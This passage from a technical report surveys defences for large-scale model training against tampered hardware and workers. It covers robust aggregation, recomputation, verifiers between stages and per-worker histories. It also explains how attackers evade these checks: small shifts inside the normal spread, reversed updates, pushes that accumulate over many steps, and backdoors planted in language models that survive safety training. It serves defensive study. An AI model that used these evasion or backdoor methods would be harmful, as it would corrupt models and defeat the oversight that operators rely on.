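Because the equation is a sum over workers, the workers can test it much as they would a gradient checksum, without seeing one another's slices. If the aggregator returned 1.3 instead of 1.08, the seven terms would add up to −1.3. A second tampered worker could hide this by publishing a false number that cancels the error, but only if the aggregator cooperated, since the aggregator holds every version of the slice and can check the numbers itself. Validators also recompute the numbers, so they can expose such a pair.

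When a validator accuses a worker of sending a false gradient, all the workers recompute it. They ban the accused worker if its hash was wrong, and the accuser if the hash was right. Recomputing can't show whether a worker failed to send its data, so any worker can have another removed for this, but is then removed too. Each pair removed includes at least one Byzantine worker, so if 7 of 16 workers are Byzantine, at most 6 of the remaining 14 are.

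Apart from the slices, the traffic per worker grows with n² and does not depend on the size of the model. With 64 replicas, n² is 4,096, which is negligible beside 70 billion gradient entries. Validation adds more overhead, since one validator among 16 workers takes up about 6% of the computation and two take up 12.5%.

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier on 16 workers, seven of which attacked from step 1,000 onwards. The other nine usually banned them all within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, accuracy recovered from every attack but one. That attack kept its changes within the normal spread, and recovering from it required a second validator. Without an attack, accuracy was at most 0.6% worse than with ordinary all-reduce. Attackers that acted only at every tenth step lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at their peak.

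They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine. With four validators, the protocol banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course at about the same time. In a 16-machine run, clipping took less than 3% of the time in each step, or less than 4% during an attack. That share would be larger on a faster network, because communication took 24 of the 28.6 seconds in a step.

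The model was nearly 4,000 times smaller than one with 70 billion parameters, and the tests measured only accuracy and loss. With one validator per step among 64 replicas, if a replica sent ten false gradients and then stopped, there would be about an 85% chance that none of them would be checked. A cluster would also need bitwise determinism, because validators compare hashes. A validator with the same trojan as the worker it checks could confirm that worker's false gradient.

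BTARD also makes it slow to replace failed hardware, because it excludes a newcomer's gradients until the newcomer has passed a number of random checks. In the experiments with fewer attackers, a probation of 1% of training time was long enough, which would be 5.6 hours in a run of 100,000 steps at 20 seconds each. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, so about 18 more failures would occur during one probation. Meta divides such a cluster into only 10 to 20 replicas, so most of them would always be on probation. Testing replacement machines outside the run would be more practical.

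### Untrusted servers

A cluster that uses parameter servers can run several copies of the server. In LiuBei, the system that El Mhamdi and colleagues built, tolerating f Byzantine servers takes at least 3f + 1 servers, or four for one bad server. Each worker normally downloads the model from just one of them and applies two tests:

- **Distance:** The worker estimates the next model from its own gradient. The downloaded model must lie within a calculated distance of this estimate.
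- **Rate of change:** The worker divides the change in its gradient by the estimated change in the model. The ratio must not be unusually high compared with earlier steps.

If the model fails either test, the worker tries the next server, so it needs at most f + 1 downloads. The servers periodically exchange their models and combine them with a robust rule, which stops the models from drifting apart. LiuBei took about 24% longer to converge than ordinary TensorFlow. Its throughput was 70% higher than that of GuanYu, an earlier system in which workers contact a majority of servers at every step.

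Both tests allow some deviation, so a tampered server can still make small changes. An operator using sliced aggregation can avoid this by having two replicas aggregate each slice in the same fixed order and compare hashes of their results. In the 64-replica example, this would raise the traffic each replica sends from 276 to 413 GB and the memory it uses from 140 to 280 GB. If the results don't match, a third machine can repeat the aggregation, using the published hashes to check that it has the original slices.

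### Inspecting updates less often

Inspecting updates separately adds less overhead when workers exchange them rarely. In DiLoCo, a training method from Google DeepMind, groups of accelerators train independently for many steps and then send only the total change in their weights, which serves as a pseudo-gradient. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a version that already collects the updates separately, although they designed it to handle hardware failures and slow machines, not attacks.

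In their main experiments, eight such groups, or learners, each trained a full copy of the model on different data. The software divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronised one per step, returning to each fragment every 24 steps. A central program on ordinary processors pulled the fragment from every available learner, merged the versions and sent back the result. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored as two-byte numbers, each learner would send 5.8 GB per step, compared with 245 GB in a ring of eight replicas. All eight versions of a fragment would take up only 47 GB, so replacing the merge with a trimmed mean would add little overhead.

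Model quality was close to that of ordinary training. A model with five billion parameters averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data-parallel training. The largest models compared had nine billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports a training run with 12 billion parameters.

Some of the features that help the system survive failures would help an attacker. The central program can proceed with an update from a single learner, so a network device that delayed the other seven would leave nothing to compare it with. A robust rule needs at least 2f + 1 updates before it can proceed. The merge also gives each learner a weight of

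tokens² / steps

based on the learner's own report of how much data it has processed. A learner that reported ten times its true number of tokens would get a weight of 100 against 1 for each of the others, or 93% of the total. The central program should therefore check these reports against the data it assigned. Even then, a tampered accelerator can affect its own learner for 24 steps before anyone inspects the result, and eight learners leave room for only a small f.

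Projects that train over the internet have gone further, because they accept contributions from strangers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced Gauntlet, a system that scores each participant's pseudo-gradient, and used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used Gauntlet for a 72-billion-parameter model. A validator measures how much a sample of the pseudo-gradients lowers the loss on small amounts of data, both assigned to the participant and not, which helps expose participants who copy someone else's work. The software also scales contributions relative to their median norm so that no one can dominate with a huge update. Inspecting separate updates is therefore feasible for large models, but a pseudo-gradient that lowered the loss and also planted a backdoor could still score well.

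### What counts as one worker

Every robust rule requires f to be small enough, and f is the number of workers, not devices. In hybrid sharded training, the accelerators within a group first add up their gradients, and each keeps one part of the sum. Accelerators in the same position in different groups then all-reduce their parts, as *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) describes. One bad accelerator has by then affected its whole group's sum, so the group counts as a single worker.

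This makes very large clusters surprisingly fragile. With 16 replicas, the median tolerates seven bad ones. Eight altered accelerators, one in each of eight replicas, would exceed that limit in a cluster of about 98,000. An operator can count f from the wiring in three steps:

1. Decide which devices an attacker could have altered together.
2. List every replica whose gradient those devices help to compute, carry or add.
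3. Count each replica once, however many altered devices it contains. The total is f.

The operator can leave out devices that another defence covers, such as switches that only forward packets protected by message authentication codes.

Suppose each of the 64 replicas has 128 accelerators in 16 machines, with eight machines per rack and 32 racks per zone. The table gives f for two layouts. The median and trimmed mean tolerate at most 31 faulty replicas.

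| Altered devices | Each replica fills two racks | Each rack holds machines from eight replicas |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 1 |
| One network card serving one machine | 1 | 1 |
| One rack switch | 1 | 8 |
| The switches of one zone | 16 | 16 to 64 |
| 40 accelerators scattered at random | About 30 | About 30 |
| 40 accelerators in one replica | 1 | 1 |

A network card that serves several accelerators still counts only once toward f if those accelerators all belong to the same replica. The switches that connect zones or buildings may carry traffic from every replica, which would make f = 64, and no robust rule can tolerate that. Traffic through these switches needs authentication codes instead.

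Placement matters as much as the number of altered devices. If 512 accelerators come from one suspect lot, putting them all in four replicas gives f = 4, while spreading them evenly gives f = 64. The operator can concentrate the lot this way and still follow the earlier advice on voting by placing each of the four replicas in a different voting group.

For coordinate-wise rules, f can be lower if the tampering affects only part of each gradient. Suppose every accelerator has its own network card, and 40 altered cards change only the data their accelerators exchange with other replicas. The cards would affect about 30 replicas. But the exchange runs in 128 separate groups, each with one accelerator from every replica. There is about a 96% chance that no group contains more than three altered cards, so a trimmed mean with f = 3 would usually be enough. Krum would need an f of about 30 because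 it compares whole gradients. If the cards also carry data within a replica, they can corrupt its entire gradient, and both rules would need an f of about 30.

Summing gradients before applying the robust rule reduces n, the number of inputs the rule receives. If switches first sum the gradients of 64 replicas in groups of eight, the rule receives only eight inputs, and one bad replica corrupts one of those eight.

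### Models split into stages

When a replica divides its model into stages, each stage passes activations (its intermediate results) to the next and sends back gradients with respect to the activations it received. An error in one stage therefore spreads to the others, and the robust rule receives only the replica's gradient, all of which may be wrong. If the software sends each batch to whichever machine is free, one bad machine can also affect several replicas in the same step.

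Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × (the average over all workers at that stage)

It does the same for the gradients that travel back, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The verifier compares each worker's data with the running average using four measures, including the average difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It sets the alarm thresholds from the normal spread of recent deviations. Five mild violations lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one. A deviation 100 times the threshold leads to an immediate ban.

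Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages. Each stage had eight workers, two of them malicious. The final loss without an attack was 3.82.

| Data altered | Change | Attackers found | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations | 1% of signs flipped | 100% | 3.83 | 4.67 |
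| Gradients between stages | Sent 100 steps late | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients between stages | Direction reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients between stages | 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined training but missed some that raised the loss only slightly. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected changes do little harm, and prove that they can shift the end point of training only by an amount proportional to the threshold. This result is reassuring about sabotage but not about backdoors, because a backdoor need not raise the loss. In a larger test, with four billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL found 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

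The method also assumes that only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps, when the verifiers learn what is normal. A trojan that was active from the start would influence that baseline. In addition, most workers at every stage must be honest. If the operator assigns workers to stages at random, this holds with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the total number of malicious workers is at most

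dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers at each. With 16 stages, 64 workers per stage and ε = 0.05, the limit is 294 of 1,024 workers. With only eight workers per stage, as in the main experiment, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

SENTINEL does not check the exchange of gradients between replicas, so it complements a robust aggregation rule. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined it with Krum and with Bulyan and found no significant effect on convergence under mixed attacks.

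*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant who controlled only one intermediate stage could plant a backdoor in a one-billion-parameter model with little effect on validation loss. Much of the backdoor survived later safety training. That participant had full control of a machine, and a trojan in a chip might not give an attacker as much control. Where several replicas hold copies of the same stage, the operator can at least compare hashes of the weights stage by stage.

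## How small, targeted changes fare against each defence

Exact checks, such as hashes and secret checksums over whole-number gradients, detect small changes as well as large ones. Robust aggregation rules and alarms on training statistics depend on how far a gradient lies from the others, so they treat a false gradient as correct if it stays within the normal spread of correct ones.

### Hiding within the normal spread

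Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an attacker can do harm with small shifts in many parameters. Designers of early robust rules had assumed that the attacker would have to send values far from the correct ones. In the attack, colluding workers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from their own correct results, without seeing anyone else's, and then all send μ + zσ. Workers here send updated parameters after each round of training, but the same reasoning applies to gradients.

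The largest useful z depends on the number of colluders. Suppose 24 of 50 workers collude. They need two more values on their side for a majority. If two correct workers happen to lie further out than μ + zσ, the colluders' value becomes the median. For f colluders among n workers, the number of correct workers they need is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. Baruch and colleagues take the largest z for which

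Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With 24 colluders among 50 workers, s is 2, the right-hand side is 0.96, and z is 1.75.

This formula slightly overstates how far the colluders can shift their values, because it assumes the two extreme values could come from any of the 50 workers, when they can come only from the 26 correct ones. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses a version that counts only the correct workers, with (n − f − s)/(n − f) on the right-hand side, which gives 1.43 for the same example. The table applies both versions to 64 workers.

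| Colluding workers | Largest shift, original formula | Largest shift, later formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.49σ | 0.27σ |
| 31 | 1.86σ | 1.55σ |

The zero means that a single worker cannot reliably make a shifted value the median. It can still move the result slightly, which matters if it does so at every step.

Krum, by contrast, fails because the colluders' gradient can lie closer to the correct gradients than they lie to one another. Suppose each of d gradient entries varies independently between workers with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two correct gradients is then about 2dσ², because both vary. The colluders' gradient has almost no random variation, so its squared distance from a correct gradient is only about (1 + z²)dσ². This is the smaller distance if z is below 1, and Krum then tends to select the colluders' gradient.

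Comparing hashes would expose colluders that send identical vectors, because replicas with different batches almost never compute the same gradient. If each colluder added random variation to avoid this, its squared distance from a correct gradient would rise to about (2 + z²)dσ², and it would lose its advantage with Krum.

The more honest workers' gradients differ from one another, the larger the changes an attacker can hide among them. In a cluster, small batches and unevenly mixed data both increase these differences. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) studied workers that add random noise to their gradients to protect private data, in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*. They proved that no aggregation rule can meet the variance condition behind Krum's original guarantee when workers add this noise, and found that larger batches restored some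 of the lost accuracy.

### What the small shifts did

Baruch and colleagues used 51 workers to train two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). In the sabotage test on CIFAR-10, 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In the backdoor tests, 12 workers (24%) trained the model to give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image, while keeping each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached 59.6% accuracy.

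| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy after sabotage | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy on normal images, with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | About 43% | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | About 33% | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | About 29% | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | About 20% | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The ordinary average did best because it diluted the false values with those of all the correct workers. The trimmed mean in these tests kept only the values closest to the median, which included most of the false ones. Krum could select a false vector outright, and accuracy under Krum fell by a third with 5% of workers colluding. The average is still no defence, because Baruch and colleagues used a larger shift and more weight on the backdoor to plant a backdoor in the MNIST model under ordinary averaging. It worked every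 time, and the model kept 95.6% accuracy on normal images.

In the sabotage test, about ten of 51 workers colluded, and the original formula allows them a shift of roughly half a standard deviation. They used twice that and still did serious damage. The formula therefore estimates when colluders can expect to control the median. It does not guarantee that smaller shifts are harmless or that an aggregation rule will remove larger ones.

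The backdoor results matter more to an operator than the sabotage results, because a model that loses half its accuracy attracts attention. On MNIST, with a model of about 80,000 parameters, the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR-10, with a model of about a million parameters, it lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points under the robust rules, which an operator with a clean run for comparison would notice. Baruch and colleagues argue that someone training a model for a new task has no clean run to compare against. The conference version, *A little is enough* (2019), adds a harder task with 100 categories, where the backdoor also reduced accuracy.

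### Reversing the update

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) attacked the direction of the update. Robust rules limit the distance between their output and the correct average, but an error within that limit can still reverse a small gradient. In one of their examples, three correct workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two altered workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

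Training reduces the loss only if the inner product of the defence's output and the true gradient (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is non-negative. Inner-product manipulation is an attack that makes it negative. The attack becomes easier late in training, when the true gradient shrinks but the variation between batches remains. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, it defeated the median with 12 altered workers and Krum with 11. Krum rejected large reversed gradients and failed only when they were small.

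These numbers of altered workers are close to the maximum each rule can tolerate. A small constant shift in the gradients can affect a long training run even when far fewer workers are altered.

### How small pushes accumulate

Suppose one of 64 replicas adds half a standard deviation to the same gradient entry at every step, and the operator uses an ordinary average. The push moves the average by 0.5σ/64, or 0.0078σ, per step. Random variation typically moves it by σ/√64, or 0.125σ, which is sixteen times as much. But the push adds up faster, as in the earlier example with four workers. After T steps, leaving out the step size, the totals are

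push: 0.0078σT  random variation: 0.125σ√T

The accumulated push equals the typical random variation after 256 steps. After 10,000 steps, the push has reached 78σ, while the random variation is typically 12.5σ. In general, if f of the n workers each add zσ per step, their combined push overtakes the random variation after about n/(fz)² steps. Thirteen colluders that each add 0.27σ need only about five steps.

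Taking the median hardly helps against the single altered replica. The replica's values lie above the others slightly more often than they should, which shifts the median by about 0.0075σ per step, nearly as much as it shifts the average. The accumulated shift takes about 435 steps to exceed the random variation, longer than with the average, but only because the median varies more.

The calculation assumes that the variation is independent from step to step, that σ and the step size stay constant, and that the push does not affect the correct gradients. In real training, the correct gradients come to oppose the push, and the drift stops once they average −0.0078σ. A parameter with a strong effect on the loss reaches that point after a small drift, while one with little effect can drift much further. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls parameters towards zero, also limits the drift.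 A backdoor can exploit directions in which the loss is almost flat, because ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger and so provide little correction.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule without a memory can prevent this kind of accumulation in general. Their result covers any method whose output would stay the same if someone shuffled the gradients among the workers at each step. That includes Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean. For every such method there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

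δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of altered workers, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The flatter the loss, the larger the error. The proof requires at least 4(1 + log t) altered workers after t steps, which is about 41 after 10,000 steps. It therefore does not strictly cover one altered replica among 64, but the mechanism is the same.

### Momentum and clipping

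A defence with a memory can use the fact that a persistent push does not average out. The simplest version is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β)gᵢ(t) + βmᵢ(t−1)

Here gᵢ(t) is worker i's new gradient, and β sets how slowly the weight of old gradients decays. Averaging shrinks the random differences between correct workers by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) but leaves a constant push unchanged. The table shows the effect on the 64-replica example. The last column assumes an attacker that reduces its push to half of the narrower spread.

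| β | Spread between correct workers | Original push of 0.5σ, as a multiple of the spread | Steps before a reduced push overtakes random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0.5 | 256 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 2.2 | About 4,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ | 7.1 | About 51,000 |

Momentum greatly slows the attack but does not stop it. After 100,000 steps with β = 0.99, the reduced push would be 1.4 times the random variation, compared with 20 times without momentum. Worker momentum also takes more memory, because each replica needs its own running average, while ordinary training can keep a single average of the summed gradient. For 70 billion parameters at four bytes each, that is 280 GB per replica, or 2.2 GB on each of 128 accelerators.

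Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with centred clipping, the rule that BTARD later adopted. It starts from the previous step's result v and updates it as

v ← v + (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

No worker can move the result by more than τ/n in one such update, and a single update was usually enough in practice. Small pushes pass through unclipped, so without momentum, clipping does little to stop them from accumulating. The formal guarantee is also loose. If a fraction δ of workers is altered, up to 10%, the squared error is at most 4,000δρ², where ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two correct vectors. With 1% of workers altered, the bound is 40ρ², though the paper does not optimise the constant.

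Centred clipping with momentum worked much better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 25 workers. Without momentum, every robust rule lost considerable accuracy under the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack. The paper's main text lists five altered workers for this test, but the appendix lists 11, which fits the shift of about 1.06σ given there.

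Karimireddy and colleagues also tested the rules on unbalanced data with no attacker. Half of the digit images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on, and each of 16 workers computed its gradient from a single image. The median, geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy, the score of a model that learns only the two most common classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit. The researchers warn that gradients in language tasks often have similarly long tails.

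A newer rule is designed to reduce an attack's effect within each step. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proves strong limits on the bias that altered workers can introduce under this rule, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, the rule nullified many existing poisoning attacks and lowered accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

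### Keeping a record of each worker

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a longer memory to identify the altered workers. Their method, SafeguardSGD, works as follows:

1. The server adds up each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. In the experiments, these were one and six passes through the training data.
2. For each window, it finds a worker whose total lies within a set distance of the totals of more than half the workers. This worker serves as the reference.
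3. It removes any worker whose total is more than twice that distance from the reference.
4. It takes an ordinary average of the remaining gradients.

After t steps, the totals of correct workers differ in proportion to √t, while a constant push has grown in proportion to t, so the push must eventually stand out. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that a worker that keeps its total below the threshold can have only a limited effect on convergence.

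They tested the method with ten workers, four of them altered. They used Baruch and colleagues' attack, with a shift of 0.3σ, and a new attack tailored to SafeguardSGD, in which the altered workers sent reversed gradients at 0.6 times their normal size. The table gives test accuracy. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model reached 91.7%.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, small shift | CIFAR-10, tailored attack | CIFAR-100, small shift | CIFAR-100, tailored attack |
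|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | 91.8% | 89.3% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 21.4% | 21.4% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Geometric median | 22.0% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Krum | 21.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 1.3% |

Krum cannot tolerate four altered workers in ten, but even with three it reached only 22.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the small shift. The best older method, Zeno, which scores each gradient on a few samples of data, reached 33.4%. SafeguardSGD caught every worker that used the small shift. Under the tailored attack it caught none on CIFAR-10, and attackers who stayed below its threshold reduced accuracy by two to eight percentage points.

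SafeguardSGD also has practical weaknesses. Setting its thresholds requires a trial run on a trustworthy worker. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that it removes a worker only after using its gradient, so one enormous false gradient gets through. Clipping would limit the damage. Its records on each worker must also follow the physical machines. If a restart gives an altered machine's worker number to a sound machine, the sound machine takes on the altered machine's history and the altered machine gets a clean record.

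On a large model, SafeguardSGD misses a change to a single gradient entry, as Krum does. Suppose the gradient has 70 billion independent entries and one of them is shifted by 0.5σ at every step. After 10,000 steps, this adds 25 million σ² to the squared distance between two workers' summed gradients, which is too little to stand out from that distance's normal variation of about 7.5 billion σ².

Comparing the totals entry by entry works much better. After 256 steps, the push has added 128σ to a total whose standard deviation is normally 16σ, a shift of eight standard deviations. If the totals follow a bell curve, a shift this large would appear by chance in fewer than one check in a hundred, even across 64 replicas with 70 billion entries each. Real gradients have longer tails, so an operator would have to set the threshold from measurements. When each replica aggregates one slice of the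 gradient, the 32-bit totals for one window take up about 2.2 GB per accelerator.

An attacker that accumulates small changes over many steps also gives random recomputation more chances to catch it. Recomputing 1% of gradients on uncompromised machines has a 92% chance of catching a replica that has altered its gradients for 256 steps, whatever the size of the changes. If momentum forces the attacker to spread the same effect over 51,000 steps, detection is almost certain. An attacker that needs only a few false gradients avoids both problems.

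### What convergence does not rule out

According to Bareilles and colleagues, (f, κ)-robustness guarantees that training converges to a point that minimises the loss on the correct workers' data, with a degradation of at most a constant times κ. A model at such a point can still contain a backdoor. If one training input in a million contains the trigger, raising the loss on those inputs by 10 raises the average by only 0.00001, and if no input contains it, the average does not change. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they defend against and consider defending against backdoors an open challenge.

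If a batch contains poisoned examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer, an untampered accelerator will correctly compute a gradient that trains a backdoor into the model. A tampered accelerator could send the same gradient without any poisoned data. A rule that compares only gradients therefore cannot distinguish a poisoned batch from a tampered device.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier studied how closely poisoned data can imitate false gradients in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024). They started with gradients designed to ruin an image classifier, including those from Baruch and colleagues' attack, and constructed images whose true gradients resembled them. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a classifier to random guessing, and the attack also succeeded against training protected by Multi-Krum. Poisoned data were generally less effective than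 false gradients because no image produces exactly the gradient an attacker wants. The attacker could see the current model and make new images at every step, which is more access than someone who only uploads data would have. The experiments support the argument about imitation, but they only destroyed accuracy and did not test the most worrying case, planting a backdoor.

Recomputation can distinguish an altered gradient from poisoned training data. A sound machine that repeats the work will get a different result if the worker reported a false gradient for a clean batch, but the same result if the worker computed the gradient correctly from a poisoned one. Voting does not detect poisoned data either, because it recovers the exact gradient of whatever data the workers receive. An operator therefore needs hashes of the approved training data as well as of the gradients, and has to inspect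 the data separately for poison.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published test of a robust aggregation rule against a gradient backdoor in the pretraining of a large language model. Ersoy and colleagues attacked later training from a single stage of the model, and adding a trigger word then cut the rate of aligned answers from 80% to 6%. They tried further safety training as a defence, but the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases. They do not report results for robust aggregation.

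The number of false gradients a backdoor requires is also uncertain. Bareilles and colleagues cite work in which poisoning a language model took a nearly constant number of examples, regardless of model and dataset size. If the same holds for false gradients, an attacker might need to act in only a tiny fraction of a long run. Recomputing 1% of gradients would then probably miss the attack, and a filter based on long-term totals would have little to add up.

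### Attacks from inside the training stack

*On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, 2022) reports that memory faults during training can plant a backdoor even when the data and training code are clean. Across five combinations of image model and dataset, the backdoor worked in 99.98% of cases on average, and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.60 percentage points. The backdoor stayed in the model after the faults ended. But the attacker had to aim the faults at chosen examples, and the models had already been pretrained on another dataset.

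In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) studied secure multiparty computation, in which several parties train a model together on data that none of them can read. In simulations, one dishonest party could shift, scale or erase gradients, which was enough to poison the model, make it less fair or extract private training data with almost no risk of detection. The attacker could not see the values it was changing, so hiding gradients from a device does not necessarily prevent the device from manipulating them. Jagielski and colleagues recommend protocols that detect deviations, which serve a similar purpose to a secret checksum on the summed gradients.

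In 2026, Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious software module that worked with an outsider who contributed training data. One poisoned example planted a backdoor that succeeded more than 97% of the time on three image datasets. Without the module, so little poison had almost no effect. Five malware scanners did not flag the module, and the backdoor detectors and data filters tested did not flag the resulting models or poisoned examples.

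None of these studies reports a test of robust aggregation. Cai and colleagues trained without it, and in Jagielski and colleagues' setting the parties compute each gradient jointly, so there are no separate gradients to compare. Rahaman and colleagues mainly tested scanners and filters. The studies show that tampering below the training script can plant precise behaviours, but they don't measure how much a trimmed mean, momentum or SafeguardSGD would have reduced the effect. Exact recomputation on a clean machine should expose a false gradient in the first and third cases, if the check covers a step when the tampering was active.

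### When most workers share the tampering

Every robust aggregation rule depends on a majority of workers being correct. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error can be unlimited once more than half the workers are altered. Correlated compromise, through a trojan in a common chip design or a malicious package in the software that every machine installs, can alter more than half the workers at once.

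Baruch and colleagues found that when every worker shifted its parameters in the same way by half a standard deviation, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations cut it to 17.5%. If all 64 replicas take part, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could have each add only 0.0078 standard deviations, which would match the effect of one replica adding 0.5.

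Keeping a history of each worker's gradients does not solve the problem and can make it worse. If 40 of 64 replicas have the same trojan, SafeguardSGD will choose one of them as its reference and may remove the 24 sound replicas. An operator should treat the sudden removal of many workers as an alarm and pause the run until someone has recomputed their gradients on independent hardware.

A shared trojan can also defeat a defence that keeps a record of each worker, if only one device is active at a time. If 64 altered replicas take turns, each replica's total shifts by about the same amount and none stands out, but together they push the model as far as one constantly active replica would. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set of altered workers can change at every step, their lower bound applies to all methods, including those with a memory. Voting would still remove these false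 gradients, because the other replicas processing the same batch would return correct ones, but it would fail if every copy of the trojan responded to the same batch in the same way.

The remaining option is a reference outside the shared design, which must be precise enough to reveal a very small push. For a gradient entry between σ and 2σ, where σ is a power of two, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078σ apart. A push of that size changes the stored number by one step, no more than the rounding difference an operator might allow between two makes of chip. A bit-for-bit comparison would catch it immediately. With a tolerance, the operator would have to average the differences over many replays and look for entries where the suspect chip's errors are always in the same direction.
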